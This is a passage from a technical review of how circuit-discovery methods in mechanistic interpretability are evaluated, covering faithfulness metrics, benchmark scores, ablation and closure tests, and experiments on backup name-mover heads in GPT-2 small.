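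The analysis treats components as logic gates and assumes that B feeds directly into the output. In real models, self-repair is usually partial, so ablating one of two alternative paths often has a small effect rather than none, and a sensitive enough search could find both. Still, Chen and colleagues report that the OR gates they found in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function, as one would expect.

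### Scoring circuits of every size

Faithfulness describes one circuit, but most methods can return a circuit of any size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, therefore measures faithfulness at many sizes and combines the results. It defines faithfulness as a ratio:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is a logit difference, *N* is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The replacement values come from a paired prompt that usually has a different answer. A circuit that does no better than ∅ scores 0, and one that matches *N* scores 1. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name movers.

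Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different goals, and they give each its own measure. With *C*ₖ for the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the connections, the measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. It rewards a method for finding components that help performance, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. It rewards a method for reproducing the model's behavior, including the effects of components that hurt performance, and 0 is best. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.2, CPR would be high at 1.2, but CMD would be 0.2. The published IOI circuit includes the negative name movers, so CMD is closer to what that circuit was meant to capture.

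The benchmark uses ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and joins the points with straight lines. Most of the area therefore comes from large circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, the same score a method would get if its circuits did nothing up to the 50% size. A method whose circuits did nothing up to the 2% size and were perfect from 5% onwards would get about 0.03. EAP-IG, the gradient method with the best average results in the benchmark, also scores 0.03 on this task. This excellent score doesn't establish that the smallest circuits work, and researchers usually want small circuits.

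The benchmark also includes a network with a planted IOI circuit, where Mueller and colleagues could compute a ROC AUC for connections. Ablating each connection separately gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but an AUC of only 0.28 on the planted circuit, below the 0.44 that random scores got. A variant of EAP-IG had almost the same CMD, 0.03, and the highest AUC, 0.81. The CMD and AUC results come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran the separate ablations on fewer examples because they are slow, but a good score on an ablation measure evidently doesn't guarantee a good membership score on another network.

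Researchers can submit circuits to the benchmark's public leaderboard, which evaluates them on private test data. Later work also cites the benchmark's ranking. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite EAP-IG's first place but use ACDC for their own experiments, because small EAP-IG circuits did badly on their task. At the size of the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. The task and the measure differ from the benchmark's, and the benchmark's first comparison doesn't include ACDC. But most of these ACDC circuits contain 3–12% of the connections, and that range contributes less than a tenth of the area in CPR and CMD.

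### A closure test for clusters of heads

The criteria so far assume that a researcher has chosen a task and searched for its circuit. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, instead clusters heads that are active on the same inputs, then ablates a cluster to see whether the model depends on it. Xu calls the second step a closure test.

To build the clusters, Xu records every head's largest attention weight at one position in each of 2,000 texts. A head counts as active on a text if this weight is above the head's median. A regression then predicts each head's activity from that of all the others, which helps separate a direct link between two heads from one that a third head explains. Heads with strong links go into the same cluster.

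The procedure relies partly on labels. Xu had already classified many heads by where they attend, and chose the number of clusters that gave the best agreement with those classes on the adjusted Rand index. When choosing which cluster to ablate, Xu also favoured clusters whose labelled heads belonged to a single class.

The closure test sets the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measures the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct next token. Five random groups of the same size serve as controls. For each measure, the *z*-score is the chosen group's effect minus the controls' average effect, divided by the controls' standard deviation. To pass, a group has to raise the loss and lower both the accuracy and the logit, with an absolute *z*-score above about 1.8 on at least one of the three measures. At most one of the five controls may raise the loss as much as the chosen group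 does.

Xu tested two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, in which a router sends each token to 8 of the 64 expert networks in a layer. The synthetic text consists of random tokens that include the pair A B once and end with A, so the correct next token is B.

| Model and text | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Change in loss, random heads | Change in correct logit | *z*, loss | *z*, logit |
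|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 | 1.8 | −2.7 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 | 36.4 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 | 2.0 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural (637 texts) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 | −5.6 | −3.0 |

The dense models pass all four tests, but Xu calls the 25-head group in Pythia 1B a weak pass because it is spread over seven layers and mixes several kinds of heads. The synthetic results are hard to interpret because the models can barely do the task. OLMo 1B gets 1% of the answers right, and the losses before any ablation are 9.5 and 9.9, close to the 10.8 expected from a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens.

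The *z*-scores on natural text are far larger, in large part because the controls varied so little. For OLMo 1B, the effects of the five controls on the loss had a standard deviation of only 0.04, so even a modest difference would produce a large *z*. With only five controls, a random group would also do more damage than all of them one time in six.

Depth is also a problem. Xu's protocol draws controls from the whole network unless stated otherwise, whereas the ablated groups are in the first two layers of OLMo 1B and the first four of Pythia 1B. Removing early heads may do more damage whichever cluster they belong to. On the synthetic text, where Xu drew the controls from the same layers as the group, the controls also did substantial damage, and the *z*-scores were only about 2.

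In Pythia 1B on natural text, the correct token's logit falls by 3.00 while the loss hardly changes. Xu suggests that later layers partly reconstruct what the missing heads contributed. The definition of the loss allows a simpler explanation. For one prediction, the loss is

log(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens) − logit of the correct token

If the correct logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must fall by 2.95. Most of the drop therefore affects the competing tokens too, and a change shared by all logits has no effect on the prediction. Removing the heads lowers accuracy from 28% to 21%, so they do matter, but less than the drop in the correct logit suggests.

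OLMoE is the case where a membership score and ablation seem to give conflicting results. Clustering its heads on all the natural text gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.006 against the labels, no better than chance. Xu then divided the texts into four sets according to which experts the router used, and clustered the heads separately within each set. In one set of 637 texts, the index rose to 0.191. When Xu divided the texts at random instead, the best of the four indices averaged 0.085 over ten attempts. The 0.191 from the router-based division is 3.05 standard deviations above that average, and no random division reached it.

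Yet ablating a 22-head cluster from this set lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 texts and by 1.25 on the others. Ablating random heads also lowered it, but by much less (0.08 and 0.20). Xu concludes that the heads in the cluster mostly add noise that worsens the model's performance.

This damages membership scores less than it appears to, because the index measures how well an entire clustering agrees with the labels, and only two of the 22 ablated heads have a label. The failure also depends on using the loss as the measure. On the 637 texts, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. Xu describes this as a change in the wrong direction, but it is damage by Xu's own criteria, and Xu elsewhere recommends this logit as the main indicator. The loss is the better guide here, because the logits of the competing tokens must have fallen even further.

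### Two groups without a head in common

Passing a removal test doesn't make a group the only circuit for a task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), an earlier study of several models, selected heads by their attention patterns and ablated them on the same kind of synthetic text. One selection in Pythia 1B contained induction heads 4.4, 7.0 and 7.1, the three heads that attended most selectively to the token after the earlier A. Another selection, which shared no heads with the first, contained eight heads that attend almost exclusively to the previous token.

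Ablating the induction heads reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and ablating the previous-token heads reduced it to 0.00%. Ablating random heads in the same layers as the induction heads gave an accuracy of 4.40%.

Xu explains this as two stages of one mechanism. A previous-token head records at B that the token before it was A, and an induction head uses that record to find B when A appears again. The stages form an AND gate, so removing either one stops the copying. A removal test therefore can't distinguish a whole circuit from any group that includes an indispensable part of it. Running each group alone would probably reveal the difference, because neither stage should copy the token without the other.

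The low baseline makes the numbers less convincing than they appear. With 2,000 prompts, the baseline of 4.05% is 81 correct answers, and 0.25% is five. The baseline is far better than guessing among thousands of tokens, but the model still fails on almost every prompt, and many kinds of disruption could destroy such a fragile ability.

The random controls vary a great deal as well. Xu compared a larger set of 11 induction-related heads in Pythia 1B with nine random sets from the same layers. Accuracy after ablating the random sets ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, which is nine times the baseline. Xu could not find a consistent reason for the increases. A single control near the baseline is therefore weak evidence that the chosen heads are special. The previous-token heads may not have had a matched control, because the study gives identical control results for both selections in its three largest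 models, although the selections differ in size and layers.

### Replacement values and random controls

The replacement value affects removal tests as well as membership scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats it as one of six choices that define an ablation. The others are how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, which token positions to include, whether to corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the earlier circuit studies compared in the paper made the same six choices.

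A result from Makou and colleagues shows how much the replacement value can matter. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, after which the model has to repeat the target. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency bands and on a mixed control condition. They call the connections that appear in all five conditions the universal core.

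They then added the connections that ACDC had found in only one condition. In Pythia 1B, these raised the core's accuracy by 0.51 when the ablated connections carried values from a corrupted prompt, by 0.43 when they carried averages, and by 0.001 when they carried zeros. How important the added connections seem therefore depends on the replacement values. The 0.001 gain doesn't show that they are useless, because zero ablation left circuits in the larger models with almost no accuracy.

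The choice of replacement values affected the conclusion. With values from corrupted prompts, connections found on one frequency band helped that band slightly more than the others, and the difference was statistically significant in every model, but with averages it wasn't significant in any. A researcher who had tried only corrupted prompts might have concluded that the models have slightly different circuits for common and rare words.

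The replacement value also matters when searching for a circuit. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, one gradient method had a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small when it searched with values from the paired prompts, and 0.28 with averages. The benchmark evaluates circuits with paired prompts, so methods that search the same way have an advantage. Xu's closure tests use only zeros, and Xu acknowledges that the contrast between the dense models and OLMoE could reverse with a different replacement value.

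Using more random controls makes the test stronger. Every circuit in the study by Makou and colleagues beat all 100 random ones, which a circuit no better than random would do about one time in 101. But the random circuits also have to be plausible alternatives. Makou and colleagues drew connections from the whole network without requiring them to link up, and connections that don't link up can hardly carry information from the prompt to the output. Random groups that match a circuit in depth and connectivity would be harder to beat.

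Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) formalised this kind of reasoning in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of the six published circuits they tested, the synthetic ones, which had been deliberately built into the network, matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests can therefore identify a clean circuit where one exists, so the mixed results for trained models are less likely to be because the tests are impossible to pass.

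### Whole components or single connections

ACDC returns connections, but researchers often evaluate the result by ablating whole components. They ablate only the heads with no connections in the circuit and keep all outgoing connections of every other head. The circuit they evaluate can therefore be much larger than the one ACDC found.

Makou and colleagues measured the difference for their universal core. The core's accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model, with all outgoing connections of its components intact. It was between 0.12 and 0.62 with only the core's own connections intact. The gap was smallest in the smallest model, at 0.22, and largest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest, at 0.85, where accuracy fell from almost perfect to very low.

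Both standards are valid, but they test different claims. Keeping all of the heads' connections is reasonable when the claim is only that those heads matter. When the claim is about how the heads pass information to each other, connections outside the circuit can contribute to performance that is credited to the circuit. An answer key of heads, such as the IOI classes, therefore requires less evidence than an answer key of connections.

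ACDC finds most of the connections missing from the core in only some conditions. In the four larger models, expanding the core to include every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Makou and colleagues conclude that the models use the same mechanism for common and rare words, and that ACDC selects somewhat different paths through it each time.

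Repeating the search on a single band supports this. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three runs. Across the models, though, a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test data as on its own. The circuits also passed the removal test, with ablation reducing accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others.

Two runs on the same band in the largest model share on average 38.5% of their combined connections. If the two circuits are the same size, about 56% of the connections in each are also in the other. A researcher who used one circuit as the answer key would therefore give the other a precision and recall of only about 56%, although both do the task about equally well and the model fails when either is removed.

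## When agreement with the labels and causal role differ

The last premise, that a method which matches the labels has found the components that do the job, can fail even when almost every label matches. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) examined the circuits that EAP finds in GPT-2 small as it selects more connections. The smallest circuit that included at least 90% of the published IOI circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it did no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. For the greater-than task, the smallest such circuit reached 51%.

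EAP selects connections, so a head can count as recovered even if the circuit lacks the connections that the head depends on. A single missing connection can matter a great deal. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"). At about 250 connections, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with a circuit based on ablating every connection separately, yet it was much less faithful. This is probably because it lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, an omission that hardly changes the overlap when the circuit has 250 connections.

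Overlap gives some information about causal role. Hanna and colleagues took a faithful circuit for each of nine tasks and ran it on the other tasks. The share of nodes that two circuits had in common correlated at 0.86 with their faithfulness on each other's task. The correlation is high partly because circuits with almost no overlap nearly always fail, and faithfulness is harder to predict in the middle of the range. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both numbers. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each connection by its importance, which would require researchers to publish importance scores along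 with their circuits.

Some newer papers report both kinds of measure. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC, cites the 0% and 51% results as its reason for measuring faithfulness as well as making the usual comparison with known circuits. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compare circuits for ten tasks by their shared connections and by running each circuit on the other tasks. They warn that the second measure can be inflated when a model's scores on normal and corrupted prompts are close together, because the formula for faithfulness divides by the gap between them.

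### Working circuits with few connections in common

A circuit can also do the task while matching almost none of the labels. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier result. They found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, and the two share only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. If the labels came from either circuit, the other would contain only 7–8% of the labeled connections.

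Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model has many different mechanisms for the task, rather than backups that become active only when something fails, but their results leave room for doubt. When they ran the network without the smaller circuit's connections, it scored the right name higher only 46% of the time, no better than chance, even though it still contained 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with the larger circuit. The search also trains its selection of connections to solve the task, so it might assemble a working path that the intact model hardly uses.

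A correct output is even weaker evidence if it comes from a single prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit could compute a very different function from the full model and happen to agree with it on one input. Averaging over many prompts makes such a coincidence less likely, but it still tests only the output. To find out whether certain heads have a particular role, researchers need an intervention designed to test for that role.

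### Three interventions on the backup heads

Gong and colleagues tested the backup name movers by running three interventions on the eight highest-ranked heads from each of several methods, so the same rankings have both a label score and causal results. The intact model's logit difference on their prompts is 2.57. It falls to 2.29 without the name movers, and to 1.27 without the eight published backups as well.

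The freezing test removes the name movers and fixes the selected heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The heads still contribute, but their outputs can't change in response to the removal. If freezing lowers the logit difference further, the change it prevented was part of the self-repair. Freezing the published backups lowers the logit difference by 0.57.

This test can only detect heads in the last two layers. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and removing them can't change the output of any head in layer 9 or earlier. The test therefore can't detect two of the published backups, 9.0 and 9.7, or 118 of the 141 candidates. Random heads drawn from the whole network are a weak control for the same reason.

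The completion test adds the selected heads to a circuit without backups. It then compares how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are removed. With the notation used for completeness earlier and *S* for the name movers, the gap is

|[*F*(*M*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *S*)] − [*F*(*C*) − *F*(*C* ∖ *S*)]|

For example, if the model loses 0.2 and the circuit loses 0.7, the gap is 0.5. The circuit without backups has a gap of 0.47, and heads that supply the missing self-repair should lower that gap.

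The knockout test removes the selected heads together with the name movers. Gong and colleagues compare the result with that of removing the name movers and the published backups. The knockout distance is the average absolute difference between the logit differences after the two removals, so a method that selected exactly the published backups would get 0.

| Selection | Label AUC | Published backups in top eight | Loss from freezing | Completeness gap | Knockout distance |
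|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published backups | – | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| CoAx, as a ratio | 0.984 | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Change in direct effect | 0.971 | – | 1.62 | – | 1.33 |
| CoAx | 0.941 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Co-activation | 0.93 | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Conditional energy | 0.758 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random heads | 0.50 (expected) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

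Conditional energy is CoAx without the subtraction. The row for the published backups gives the completeness gap of the documented circuit.

Gong and colleagues say that the CoAx selection closely matches the published knockout. The knockout distance alone is weak support for this. Removing only the name movers leaves a logit difference of 2.29, which is 1.02 above the published knockout's 1.27. An empty selection would therefore have a distance of about 1.02, close to CoAx's 0.99. Random heads do worse than an empty selection, presumably because removing them causes other disturbances.

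The full output gives better support. Gong and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far each knockout's predictions are from those of the published knockout. The divergence is 0.17 for CoAx, 0.07 for its ratio version, and 0.47 for both co-activation and random heads.

### Good label scores with the wrong role

Co-activation ranks the backups almost as well as CoAx does, but its knockout distance of 1.79 is larger than that of random heads. This is partly because the AUC covers all 141 candidates while the interventions use only the top eight, and just three of co-activation's top eight are published backups. That can't fully explain the difference, because CoAx has only one more, and the ratio version has nearly two more than CoAx but exactly the same knockout distance. The knockout distance evidently also depends a lot on which unlabelled heads a method selects.

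Ranking heads by the change in direct effect fits the original labels better than CoAx does, but gives a knockout distance that is larger by 0.34 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.45). The top eight heads in this ranking repeatedly include head 10.7, a negative name mover, which could contribute to the larger distance.

If 10.7 pushes the right name's logit down less once the name movers are gone, its direct effect rises, just as a backup's does, and the model's answer improves. Freezing the head would keep it pushing down at full strength, which could explain why this selection loses 1.62, nearly three times as much as the published backups. In the knockout test, removing 10.7 would have the opposite effect from removing a backup, because 10.7 lowers the right name's logit and a backup raises it.

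Negative name movers may also explain why co-activation has the largest freezing loss, at 1.97. They attend to names as the name movers do, so they are probably active on the same prompts. Gong and colleagues don't give this explanation, and testing it would require repeating the interventions without the negative name movers.

A head can take part in self-repair without meeting the published definition of a backup. A membership score for backups counts head 10.7 as an error, but 10.7 was never eligible for the list because it already had another class. Its absence from the list therefore doesn't show whether it helps the model recover.

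### Large effects from the wrong heads

AtP* selects none of the eight backups, yet freezing the heads it does select causes a loss of 1.36, more than twice the loss from freezing the backups themselves. All of this loss must come from heads in layers 10 and 11 that aren't on the list. Negative name movers are again likely candidates, because AtP* is designed to find heads that already matter in the intact model.

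The knockout test shows why the amount of damage is a poor guide. After removal of the name movers and the published backups, the model still prefers the right name on 71% of prompts. Removing the CoAx selection instead of the published backups gives 78%, and removing the AtP* selection gives 18%. Ranking the methods by damage would put AtP* far ahead, though its knockout is the least like the published one.

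On unrelated text, the published knockout changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for CoAx and 0.47 for both AtP* and conditional energy. These changes are another reason for caution, because removing heads that many tasks rely on will also hurt IOI, even if those heads have no special role in it.

Conditional energy does best on a different test, completeness, with a gap of 0.18. It finds only one backup, and freezing the heads it selects causes a drop of only 0.03, so these heads hardly change when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues take this to show that matching the size of a response doesn't identify the heads responsible for it.

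Another weakness of the completeness gap is that it is informative only if the circuit is known to do the task. A circuit whose output never changed would lose nothing when the name movers were removed, so its gap would equal the full model's loss. That loss is 0.28 with zero ablation, but the completion test uses averages, and Wang and colleagues found a loss of only 5% with those. An unresponsive circuit could therefore have a gap between 0.1 and 0.3, as good as any selection in the table.

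Ablation can also fail to distinguish one task's circuit from another's. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including IOI, in several models with billions of parameters. For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating its own. On average, the drops in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit and another task's circuit differed by only 0.7 percentage points for circuits from EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points for circuits from relevance patching, a related method.

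Circuits for different tasks share many MLP layers. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task. If the EAP-IG circuit were used as the answer key, the membership score would often be lower for the relevance-patching circuit for the same task than for an EAP-IG circuit for a different task.

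Li and Subramani got a different result for individual neurons. Ablating a task's neurons reduced performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so there was almost no fixed set of circuit members to score against.

### Errors or missing members

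A defender of a low-scoring method can reply that the unlabelled heads are real members missing from the reference. This is plausible for the backups. Gong and colleagues measured how much heads add directly to the logit difference before and after the name movers are removed. The combined contribution of the eight backups rises by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. By this measure, slightly more than half of the compensation comes from heads outside the list, although some of that share may be reduced opposition from the negative name movers.

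The freezing test supports the same conclusion. Only four of the eight heads that CoAx selects are published backups, but freezing its selection causes a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing all eight published backups. Unless the heads interact in an unusual way, some of the four unlabelled heads must be helping the model recover.

Heads 11.1 and 11.6, from Gong and colleagues' second set of backup labels, are the best candidates for missing backups. Freezing that set's five heads causes a drop of 0.51 in the same kind of test, compared with 0.13 for controls from the same layers. But three of the five are published backups and could account for the whole difference, so 11.1 and 11.6 still need to be tested separately. CoAx's AUC of 0.983 on this set means that it orders only about 12 pairs wrongly, so it must rank both heads within roughly the top 17. One or both may be among the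 four "errors" in its top eight.

The AtP* selection shows that a large effect isn't enough to identify a head as a missing backup. The head's influence should also grow when the name movers are removed, as it does for the published backups. Ablating one of those backups lowers the logit difference by 0.046 on average in the intact model and by 0.102 after the name movers are removed. For the heads that CoAx selects, the average rises from 0.112 to 0.136, so their effect is larger in the intact model but grows less.

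This casts doubt on whether the four unlabelled heads are dormant backups. The eight selected heads gain about 0.19 in total. If the four published backups among them are typical of the full list, they gain 0.22, which leaves no growth for the other four. CoAx measures changes in all the logits, so it may have selected those heads because their effect on other tokens grew. The freezing result suggests that some of the four take part in self-repair, which they could do without being dormant backups.

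Testing each of the four heads separately would help show which are real backups. Ablating a real backup should lower the correct name's logit if the name movers have already been ablated, and lower it much less if other heads of similar importance have been ablated instead. The head should also attend to the correct name and copy it, and ablating it should have little effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. A head that fails most of these tests was probably included by mistake, even if ablating it greatly reduces performance.

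The heads just below CoAx's top eight look more like errors. Removing the next eight together with the name movers gives a knockout distance of 2.03 and changes predictions on unrelated text by 0.86, more than nine times as much as the published knockout. This suggests that these eight include heads the model needs for language in general, although one or two may be real backups.

The knockout distance can't decide the question because, like the AUC, it uses the published backup labels as its standard. A method that found a real ninth backup could be penalised, since removing that head would do damage that the published knockout doesn't. Freezing and completion don't use the labels, but neither can distinguish a backup from every other kind of head that affects the response.

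### How far the results extend

All the figures in the table come from one model, one task and eight labelled heads. Gong and colleagues chose the tests and developed one of the methods being compared. They repeated the experiments on four sets of prompts, so their intervals measure how much the results vary between prompts but not between circuits.

A broader experiment, also on GPT-2 small, compared CoAx scores with the effects of freezing individual heads, across four classes of removed heads and three wordings of each task. The two were positively correlated in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.20 when the name movers were removed, even though CoAx recovers the published backups in that case with an AUC of 0.94. Ties probably weaken the correlation, because most heads come too early in the network to react to the removal. Still, the contrast is a reason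 not to read a CoAx ranking as a ranking by how much each head contributes to self-repair.

Other researchers have started to use CoAx, but their work does not check these results. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compares IOI circuits in two versions of GPT-2 small, one trained to resist adversarial inputs, and uses CoAx to check whether self-repair distorts the comparison. The circuits in that check have only 10 to 14 nodes and are far from fully faithful.

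Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by each method, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. Removing CoAx's heads did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. But this test ranks methods higher for doing more damage, which was misleading in the knockout experiment on GPT-2 small. AtP*'s knockout was the furthest from the published one in that experiment, yet across these eight models AtP* averaged 6.86 times the damage of random heads, slightly more than CoAx's 6.70.
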